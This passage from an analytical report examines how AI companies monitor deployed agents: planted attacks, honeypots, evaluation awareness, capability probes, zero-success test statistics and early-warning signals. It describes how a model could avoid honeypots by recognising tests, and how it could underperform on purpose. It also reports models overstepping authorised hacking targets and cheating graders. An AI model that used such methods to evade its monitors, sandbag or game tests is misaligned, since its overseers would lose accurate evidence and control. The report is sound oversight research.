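This creates a conflict between measuring recall and improving it. Suppose reviewers read 50 flags a week and the company adds two planted attacks to each week's batch. It will have 60 results after 30 weeks. But planted attacks will make up 4% of the queue, far more than real attacks do, which may make the reviewers more alert than usual. To keep planted attacks at one flag in 1,000, the company could add only one every 20 weeks, and 60 results would take 23 years. Its best option is probably to keep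 planting attacks permanently, so that reviewers always work under the conditions in which their recall was measured. If it stops, their recall may fall.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

GovAI studied how OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with planted attacks, and found no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring. It concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either company's monitoring works overall.

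Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the constructed attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. Its test of one filter used five transcripts, far too few to estimate that rate. OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports provides little evidence about subtle attacks.

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment.
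2. Report the fraction of constructed attacks that reach human review.
3. Report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the constructed attacks similar to those that a real attacker might carry out.

An invented example shows why the second and third figures matter. The monitor flags 57 of 60 planted attacks, the filter passes 46 of these to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 37. A company that published only the first result would report a 95% detection rate, although the whole process catches 62%, with a confidence interval from about 48% to 74%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50, so losses at the later stages are plausible there.

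Detection time also belongs on the list. OpenAI took 69 days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and that would still count as a success if a report gave only the fraction of attacks detected.

### Old attacks and stronger attackers

The fifth recommendation is the hardest to meet because nobody has a collection of real attacks to copy. According to *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), the choice of test attacks can mislead anyone measuring how much a monitor misses.

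This uncertainty can be much larger than the statistical kind. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of planted attacks, but 30% of real attacks would be of a kind nobody thought to plant. The monitor's overall recall would be about 67% if it caught none of those and about 97% if it caught all of them. Planting 6,000 attacks of the familiar kinds instead of 60 would not narrow this range.

A fixed set of attacks written by testers becomes less informative as the model improves. It can show that the monitor hasn't deteriorated, but not whether the agent's own attacks have become harder to catch.

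To find out, the company can have the current model, with its current tools, produce new attacks in an isolated environment. Suppose the same monitor catches 57 of the 60 old attacks but only 45 of 60 new ones. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If testers put similar effort into both sets, it is direct evidence that attack capability has risen, and more specific than any passive signal. Catching 57 of the 60 new attacks would be less informative, because the model may not have produced its best attacks. Testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may have underperformed on purpose.

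### Decoys for intruders and decoys for models

Honeypots come from computer security, where defenders have long left decoy credentials on their systems, such as a password or access key that opens nothing of value. Employees have no reason to use one, so anyone who tries is probably an intruder. This largely avoids the base-rate problem of ordinary monitoring. If legitimate work almost never triggers the alarm, most alarms are real even when intrusions are rare.

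A decoy gives less clear results with an AI agent, because the agent has legitimate access and often explores. An agent repairing a broken login may try every key it finds. Its operators then have to decide whether it was attacking, overstepping its instructions or being thorough. They can make the result clearer by telling the agent in advance which credentials it may use.

A model also has to notice the opportunity before it can take it. If a weak model never opens the folder containing a decoy key, its failure to use the key is not evidence about its propensity. When a more capable successor finds the key and uses it, the operators may conclude that propensity has risen, although the earlier model might have done the same if it had found the key. Recording whether each model saw the key helps distinguish a higher propensity from a better ability to find it.

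In one prominent honeypot test, however, the newer model overstepped less often. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see if they would go beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. This appears to be the test described in the critical post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*. According to the post, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set called ExploitGym and modified the software around the test to include a second copy of the kind of secret text that proves success.

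Astra is the more capable hacker, so its perfect score is probably not due to inability. It may be less inclined to overstep, or it may have recognised the test. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show reliability across settings.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, the ability of models to tell tests from real use, has become easy to demonstrate. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).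 Needham and colleagues (2025) had already measured scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work, though with different records and questions.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

Other researchers count how often models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. In figures that Li and colleagues cite, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% of cases during training. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. The rate can also be lower in a later model. The trade publication Forkast reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research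 found stated awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose again with Astra, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, according to the news site Transformer.

Such counts miss whatever the model doesn't say. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

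A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and that inducing it made such behaviour less common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A company therefore can't assume either that awareness has spoiled its honeypots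 or that it hasn't.

If awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, it can create a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 12% of the honeypots it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. When it recognises 16% of them, the measured rate is about 10%. If it later recognises 60%, the rate falls to about 5%. The company would see misbehaviour halve, although the model's propensity to misbehave hadn't changed. Better recognition of tests would also help an attacker, so the honeypot results would look more reassuring as the model became more dangerous.

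A model that recognizes tests imperfectly can still avoid most honeypots while attacking at most real opportunities. Suppose it classifies 80% of honeypots and 5% of real opportunities as tests, and attacks in all other cases. It would then attack in 20% of honeypots and 95% of real opportunities.

### Real work and comparisons of awareness

Designers can remove many of the obvious signs of a test by building honeypots from real work, much as OpenAI's deployment simulation replays real conversations. But ordinary work seldom contains a tempting opportunity to do harm, so they have to add one, and the model may recognize the test from that addition.

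A model may also recognise realistic tasks as tests. SWE-bench uses software problems from real projects, and GDPval uses tasks modelled on professional work. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind such tasks, it almost always answered that somebody wanted the work done. But when they asked where the same records came from, it usually said a test. A company that asked only the first question would have concluded that its tests were convincing.

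Replayed conversations can also carry traces of the model that originally took part in them. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations and then judge whether the results came from a test. Even after rewriting, conversations that originally involved Claude seemed more like real use than those that involved GPT or Gemini models. The researchers recommend testing a model with real conversations from its own model family, which a company can usually take from its own traffic.

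Another remedy is to compare how often the model shows signs of suspecting a test in honeypots and in similar ordinary work. If the rate is 3% in both, the honeypots probably don't stand out. If it is 30% in honeypots and 3% in ordinary work, a low rate of misbehaviour in the honeypots is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. The company can also exclude the cases where the model voiced suspicion and see whether the result changes, as OpenAI did when it compared flags for Astra and Sol. Both checks depend on the model revealing its suspicions. If it reveals them less often over time, both rates may be 3% even though it recognises most of the honeypots.

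Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look there for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six open models it examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A company could run its honeypots with and without such an adjustment, and a large difference would be a warning that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But the company could not confirm that the adjusted model was behaving as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues could, because they had trained that behaviour into their model.

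## Repeated capability tests and when to run them early

Canary tasks and capability probes both test skills an attack needs. A canary task is small enough to repeat every day, but it covers one skill and uses only the tools and budget the agent has in ordinary work. A capability probe is a larger test in which testers try to get the model's best performance on hard tasks. Probes take a lot of computing and staff time, so a company has to decide how to set them up, how often to run them, and when to run one early.

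### A fixed set-up and the best available one

Testers should run each probe in two configurations. The fixed configuration keeps the same tools, instructions, agent software and token budget as the first probe. The best current configuration uses everything operators have added since, along with the largest budget and best agent software the testers can get.

The fixed configuration can't detect an elicitation gain in a single deployed model, because the weights are the same and the set-up leaves out the changes that could have improved the results. These invented success rates show the difference.

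| | Fixed configuration | Best current configuration |
|---|---|---|
| March | 20% | 22% |
| September | 20% | 41% |

A company with only the first column would conclude that nothing had changed, although the model as people now use it succeeds almost twice as often. The fixed run is still useful as a control. If its score rose to 30% with the same weights, and chance couldn't explain the rise, the company would check whether a task had leaked, the grader had become more lenient, or the provider had changed the model without notice. The fixed configuration also lets the company compare a model fairly with its successor.

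Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the configuration can matter. In a test of making a piece of code run faster, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard agent software and a 427-fold speed-up with experimental software. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours, so changing the software moved Opus 4.6 from below the 8-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark.

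Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, reached 399-fold with the standard software. On this task, the new software helped Opus 4.6 slightly more than switching to Mythos Preview did. The test is noisy because it records only the best result (the older Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 with the standard software). But anyone who tested only with the standard software would have thought that a roughly 400-fold speed-up first became possible with Mythos Preview, when Opus 4.6 could already achieve it with the new software.

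In June 2026, Anthropic again used two set-ups to test Claude Mythos 5 on designing RNA sequences. In the first, models had two hours and a million tokens. In the second, they had 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts with their scores. The second set-up improved the results of three recent models on every measure except the accuracy of their predictions across all sequences. Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the reports together, so we can't tell from the test which of them helped. It gave every model the same eight reports, so differences in the reports can't explain why some models gained more than others.

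The best configuration keeps changing, so its scores are hard to compare over time. When testers upgrade the configuration, they can run the previous version once more on the current model. If the old version scores 30% and the new one 41%, the 11-point difference comes from the upgrade.

Even a fixed configuration needs checking. Anthropic reran its tests on Opus 4.6 after finding a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million. It also caught Mythos Preview cheating in two new ways. In one test, the model moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and in another it trained a forecasting model on the grader's own test data. Anthropic checked all the records automatically and had people validate the top scores. Without such checks, a company could mistake cheating for a gain in the skill it meant to measure.

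### How much capability can grow between probes

Suppose a model's capability doubles every T months. After t months it is 2^(t/T) times its starting level, so between probes D months apart it grows by a factor of

2^(D/T)

If capability doubles every four months and probes come every six, capability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between probes. A company that wants to be safe until the next probe therefore needs the level it considers dangerous to be at least 2.8 times the capability it measures.

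Recent estimates of T measure capability by how long a person would take to do the tasks that models can complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that METR's figure for this task length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. For cybersecurity tasks, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's November 2025 estimate was eight months.

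| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

A company that had set a six-month margin of 1.7 from the institute's first estimate would have needed a margin of 2.4 under the second estimate.

Company frameworks set intervals of roughly this length. In February 2026, Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the same interval in August. Some earlier frameworks also based the timing of tests on improvements other than new models. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress, and Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a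 new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

Anthropic's current policy also requires it to publish an update between risk reports if it releases a "significantly more capable" model. Because this condition depends on a release, as worded it would not require an update if operators gave better tools to a model already in service.

Delays in reporting add to the interval. The August report covered events up to 15 July and came out about a month later. If the next report came out six months after that, readers would by then be relying on evidence seven months old. With a doubling time of four months, growth over those seven months would be a factor of 3.4.

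The margin determines when safeguards have to be ready. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours. With a margin of 2.8, the company needs its stronger safeguards in place when a probe shows that the model can complete 14-hour tasks. This is the "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues proposed, and its width depends on the timing of the probes.

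The published doubling times mostly reflect new models with new weights, so a single deployed model may improve more slowly than they suggest. A company can roughly estimate its own model's rate by probing it twice, each time in the best configuration available at the time. For example, if the length of tasks the model can complete grew from four hours to six in six months, its doubling time was about ten months.

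The calculation also assumes smooth growth, so it fails if capability jumps suddenly. Suppose the probe shows that the model can complete 14-hour tasks, and the next day a new piece of agent software triples that to 42 hours. The company won't probe the model again for six months. A margin wide enough for both the tripling and the usual growth would be a factor of about 8.5, so the company would need the stronger safeguards before the model could complete five-hour tasks. A less burdensome solution is to run an extra probe before any planned change that could cause a jump, such as a new tool or a much larger budget.

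The tests can also be too limited to measure a model's full capability. Shah reports that the institute capped its cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens, although it used up to 100 million in other experiments and expects larger budgets to raise performance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a test gives only a minimum, a company can't calculate how much of its margin is left.

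### Index trends and saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The model solved each challenge in all ten trials, so a stronger model could not score higher.

One response is to combine many tests into an index, so that hard tests can still distinguish between models after easy ones saturate. Anthropic adapted its index from one by the research group Epoch AI. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It places model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. A model doesn't have to be run on every benchmark. A score of 50% on one suggests a capability near that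 benchmark's difficulty, and results on others narrow the estimate.

Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. To look for a change of trend, it took these steps:

1. Keep only the highest-scoring configuration of each Claude model, and leave out models that didn't beat all earlier ones.
2. Choose a date that divides the series into an early part and a late part.
3. Fit a straight line to each part.
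4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates Anthropic chose. All three ratios indicate that progress sped up. The range is wide because only a few models remain after the first step. The index is also least precise at the top, since most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview.

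The cause of the change is harder to establish. Anthropic attributed it to advances by its human researchers. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi points out that Mythos Preview is larger than its predecessors, and describes an analysis by Ramez Naam that found no acceleration when it included models from other companies. On that view, Claude had been behind OpenAI's models and then moved narrowly ahead. thezvi still thinks the break in Claude's own trend is real, because the index had consistently put earlier Claude models below their rivals.

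Because Anthropic treats different configurations as separate models in the index, a company could measure post-deployment gains by scoring one model with its old and new tools and comparing the results. But the trend line includes only models that beat all earlier ones, so it would not change if better tools improved last year's model to just below the level of this year's.

Specific tests and an index can also give different results. By August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model called Model 2. thezvi notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. But on a new test called CoBench, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi suspects that the index underestimates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal research and neglected more general skills. A company that tracks attack capability could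 also underestimate a model if its index consisted mostly of science questions and office work.

Anthropic developed CoBench because its earlier tests of research automation had saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that most of these tests were already saturated in February. In April, Anthropic said the tests could no longer show that a model was below the level of concern. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a similar statement in the August report that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in capability.

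CoBench measures how often a model finds the root cause of a real problem that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which leaves room for later models to improve but also makes Mythos Preview's score look low compared with other models' scores. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Staff opinion also became more important. In April, Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its agent software. These four estimates are in effect forecasts of elicitation gains, which few published tests include. But Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, as they had for the previous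 model. METR (2026) criticised the use of a staff survey as evidence in the February report and asked for more leading indicators, measures that change before the risk does.

Judgement-based measures can also fail to settle whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate was for a different internal model from the one Anthropic was releasing, and Anthropic decided that the new model didn't meet the threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that nobody could be confident in that decision given METR's range. The objection is strong because the range includes the threshold and the best estimate is just below it.

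Counts of real results have no maximum score, so they don't saturate in the same way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software weaknesses in a benchmark, so a later model could improve by only about ten points. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model had roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding new bugs. That may understate the improvement, because each round of fixes leaves fewer and subtler bugs to find. But nobody can repeat the search under the same conditions, since the bugs from the last round have been fixed.

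### What a test with no successes proves

Some probes have the opposite problem, because the model never succeeds. Testers then often divide a dangerous task into steps, set up the situation at the start of each step, and let the model try that step several times. If it fails every time, the result looks reassuring. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such a result proves about a model that can keep trying in deployment.

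One calculation estimates how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing a whole four-step task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. An attempt is one try at one step. The calculation uses test results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every step.

The record supports the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

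The two numbers follow from a short calculation:

1. Suppose the agent succeeds at each step with probability p. The chance of 40 failures in 40 attempts is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so the record can't rule out a success rate that high.
2. If a failure erases everything, the agent needs four successes in a row. The chance of this from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. A series of B attempts has B − 3 possible starting points, so the total risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. It stays below 1% up to 169 attempts.
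3. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, in any positions. With p at 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and passes 1% at the eleventh.

The steps don't need to be equally hard for the limits of 169 and 10 to hold. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved that both limits hold for any mix of success rates consistent with the record. A computer-assisted proof raised the first limit to 185.

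The amount of testing needed for a longer deployment also depends on how much progress a failure erases. For a four-step task with a small risk of success, allowing 16 times as many attempts requires about twice as many tests if a failure erases everything, four times as many if there is one checkpoint in the middle, and 16 times as many if the agent keeps all its progress. To support a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 tests with no successes if a failure erases everything, and 16 million if the agent keeps all its progress. Tests with no successes are therefore of little use for an agent that saves its work and runs for months.

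These limits assume that the agent's chance of success at each step in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. The tests can't confirm it. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its attempts, or if the situations that testers prepare are harder than the ones it reaches by itself. The calculation also excludes shortcuts that skip a step.

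A hidden common cause can also make the assumption fail. Suppose one deployment in ten includes a password that makes every step easy. Tests in fresh copies of the environment would show a 10% success rate at each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of completing two of them with one attempt at each would be 1%, but the real chance is 10%.

Elicitation gains after deployment undermine the assumption. If a new tool doubles the success rate at every step, the chance of four successes in a row rises by a factor of 16, and the limit falls from 169 attempts to 13. A memory that lasts between sessions could lower the limit to 10 by letting the agent keep its progress after a failure, even if the agent got no better at any single step. The record of 40 failures would be the same, so a company has to repeat the test, or at least the calculation, when it gives an agent a memory.

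### Deliberate underperformance

Probes also rely on the model trying to succeed. A model may instead underperform deliberately, which is often called sandbagging, for example to avoid restrictions that would follow from a high score. This violates the transport assumption, since the model would succeed more often in deployment than in the test. Poor elicitation also makes the score too low, but in that case the model is trying and the testers haven't given it the right tools or instructions.

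Sandbagging is difficult to detect from scores alone. In an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on correct examples brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement after training was not proof of sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a capability probe, because the company mainly needs to know what the model can do, and the training reveals that whether or not the model was hiding it.

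When a new model scores lower than an earlier one on a test of dangerous skills, the drop could be an early sign of sandbagging, but it can also have an innocent explanation. On one long biology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic looked at the responses and found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often left out small steps that earned points. It concluded that the relevant ability had not declined.

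Companies can also compare an agent's performance in probes with its ordinary work. If an agent regularly finds subtle bugs for its users but misses similar ones in a probe, testers should suspect sandbagging or a badly designed test. Anthropic argued in its August report that monitoring would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time. thezvi agrees, but adds that a model may also do poor work because it lacks motivation, which already happens to some extent and is harder to catch. Such a model's reasoning would not reveal a plan to underperform, because it has no such plan.

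Evaluation awareness makes sandbagging easier, because a model has to recognise a test to underperform on it selectively. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. This weakens the case for taking a low score at face value, though it is not evidence that either model underperformed.

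### Combining cheap signals to trigger an early probe

Between scheduled probes, a company can use signals that are easier to collect to decide whether to test early. These include the canary success rate, an alarm from a cumulative-sum chart of flags, the number of steps agents complete without help, and reports from staff. Several of these signals together can be convincing, even though none is on its own.

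The usual way to combine them is Bayes' rule. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that attack capability has risen materially since the last probe. The odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if capability has risen than if it hasn't. For example:

| Chance of the signal in a month | If capability has risen | If it hasn't | Likelihood ratio |
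|---|---|---|---|
| More canary tasks succeed | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Flags pass the alarm level | 60% | 10% | 6 |

If the signals are independent in both situations, the company multiplies the odds by both ratios. The odds become 24 to 19, a probability of about 56%. The first signal alone would give 17% and the second alone 24%.

The weakest assumption is that the two signals are independent. Suppose the same AI monitor grades the canary tasks and raises the flags, and an update makes it grade more leniently and flag more readily. Both signals would then appear even if the agent had not changed. If the company knows about the update and is sure it would have caused both signals whether or not the agent had changed, the combined likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%.

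The company may not know about the update, particularly if another company runs the monitor. Suppose such updates happen in 5% of months and always trigger both signals. Suppose also that the chances in the table already include them. Without a rise in capability, both signals appear together in 5.3% of months instead of 1%. With a rise, they appear together in 25.3%. The combined ratio is 4.8, and the probability of a rise is 20% instead of 56%. In this example, because the signals share a cause, the two together are weaker evidence than the second would seem to be alone.

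A company should therefore choose signals with different sources. For example, a program can grade canary tasks, and computing records show how long agents work. Neither signal depends on a monitor. But a new type of work could still affect all of these signals, so the company should check what else changed that month before it combines them by multiplying.

The likelihood ratios are also uncertain, because few companies will have seen many confirmed rises in attack capability. Companies could estimate the ratios from past upgrades by checking how each signal changed when operators added a tool that a probe later showed had raised attack capability. If the true ratios were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 6, the two signals together would raise the probability to 24%.

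### False alarms, missed alarms and what to do meanwhile

Whether 24% or 56% justifies an early probe depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed one. A false alarm uses staff time and computing, delays work, and makes people less likely to take the next alarm seriously. A missed alarm leaves the company relying on safeguards that it tested against a weaker attacker.

Suppose that leaving a rise undetected for six months would cost five times as much as a probe. If the probe is certain to find a rise, it is worth running when the probability of a rise is above 20%. The second signal alone would justify a probe because it puts that probability at 24%, but the first signal alone puts it at only 17%.

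An early probe is also harder to justify when the next scheduled one is near. If the harm from a missed rise is proportional to how long it goes unnoticed, the probability of a rise needed to justify an early probe is 20% with six months to go, 40% with three and 60% with two. Even the 56% probability from the combined evidence would fall just short in the last two months, although the company might still want an early probe if a single attack could do irreversible damage.

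A simple rule can replace the calculation, but its effect depends on how strict it is. With the independent signals in the table, a company that probes whenever either signal appears would probe in 76% of months after a real rise and in 19% of months without one, which is about two false alarms a year. If it waited for both signals in the same month, it would have a false alarm about once in eight years, but it would probe in only 24% of months after a rise. A sensible compromise is to run a small probe after one signal and a full one after both.

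A full probe may take weeks, and the company has to decide what its agents may do in the meantime. The first measures should be cheap and easy to reverse:

- Stop adding tools and raising budgets, so that the probe tests the system that is actually running.
- Keep all records that would otherwise expire, including those from before the alarm.
- Rescore the fixed set of old trajectories, which can show within hours whether the monitor has changed.
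- Monitor all work that involves sensitive systems, and require human approval for actions that nobody can undo.

If the evidence is stronger, the company can remove the newest tool or pause the riskiest work. After its models reached the internet during tests, Anthropic paused its evaluations while it added new protections, including the classifier that blocks suspicious actions in test environments, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version of Mythos Preview before giving staff wide access to it, and first used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. A company could likewise start by giving a new tool only to a few teams whose work it monitors closely.

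Someone needs the authority to take these steps before the probe is finished. A written rule stating who receives each alarm and which measures that person can order alone would reduce the risk that a warning gets lost, as one did at OpenAI in May.

The probe's result should change the probability of a material rise in capability but may not settle the question. Suppose the probe detects 80% of material rises and reports one in 5% of cases where there is none. A positive result then raises a prior probability of 56% to 95%. The company should repeat its control evaluation with a red team that has the same tools and budget as the model, and keep the restrictions until the safeguards pass. A negative result lowers the probability to 21%, which is still about four times the original probability of 5%. That result would justify lifting the most burdensome restrictions, but the company should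 also look for another explanation of the signals and schedule the next probe sooner than usual.
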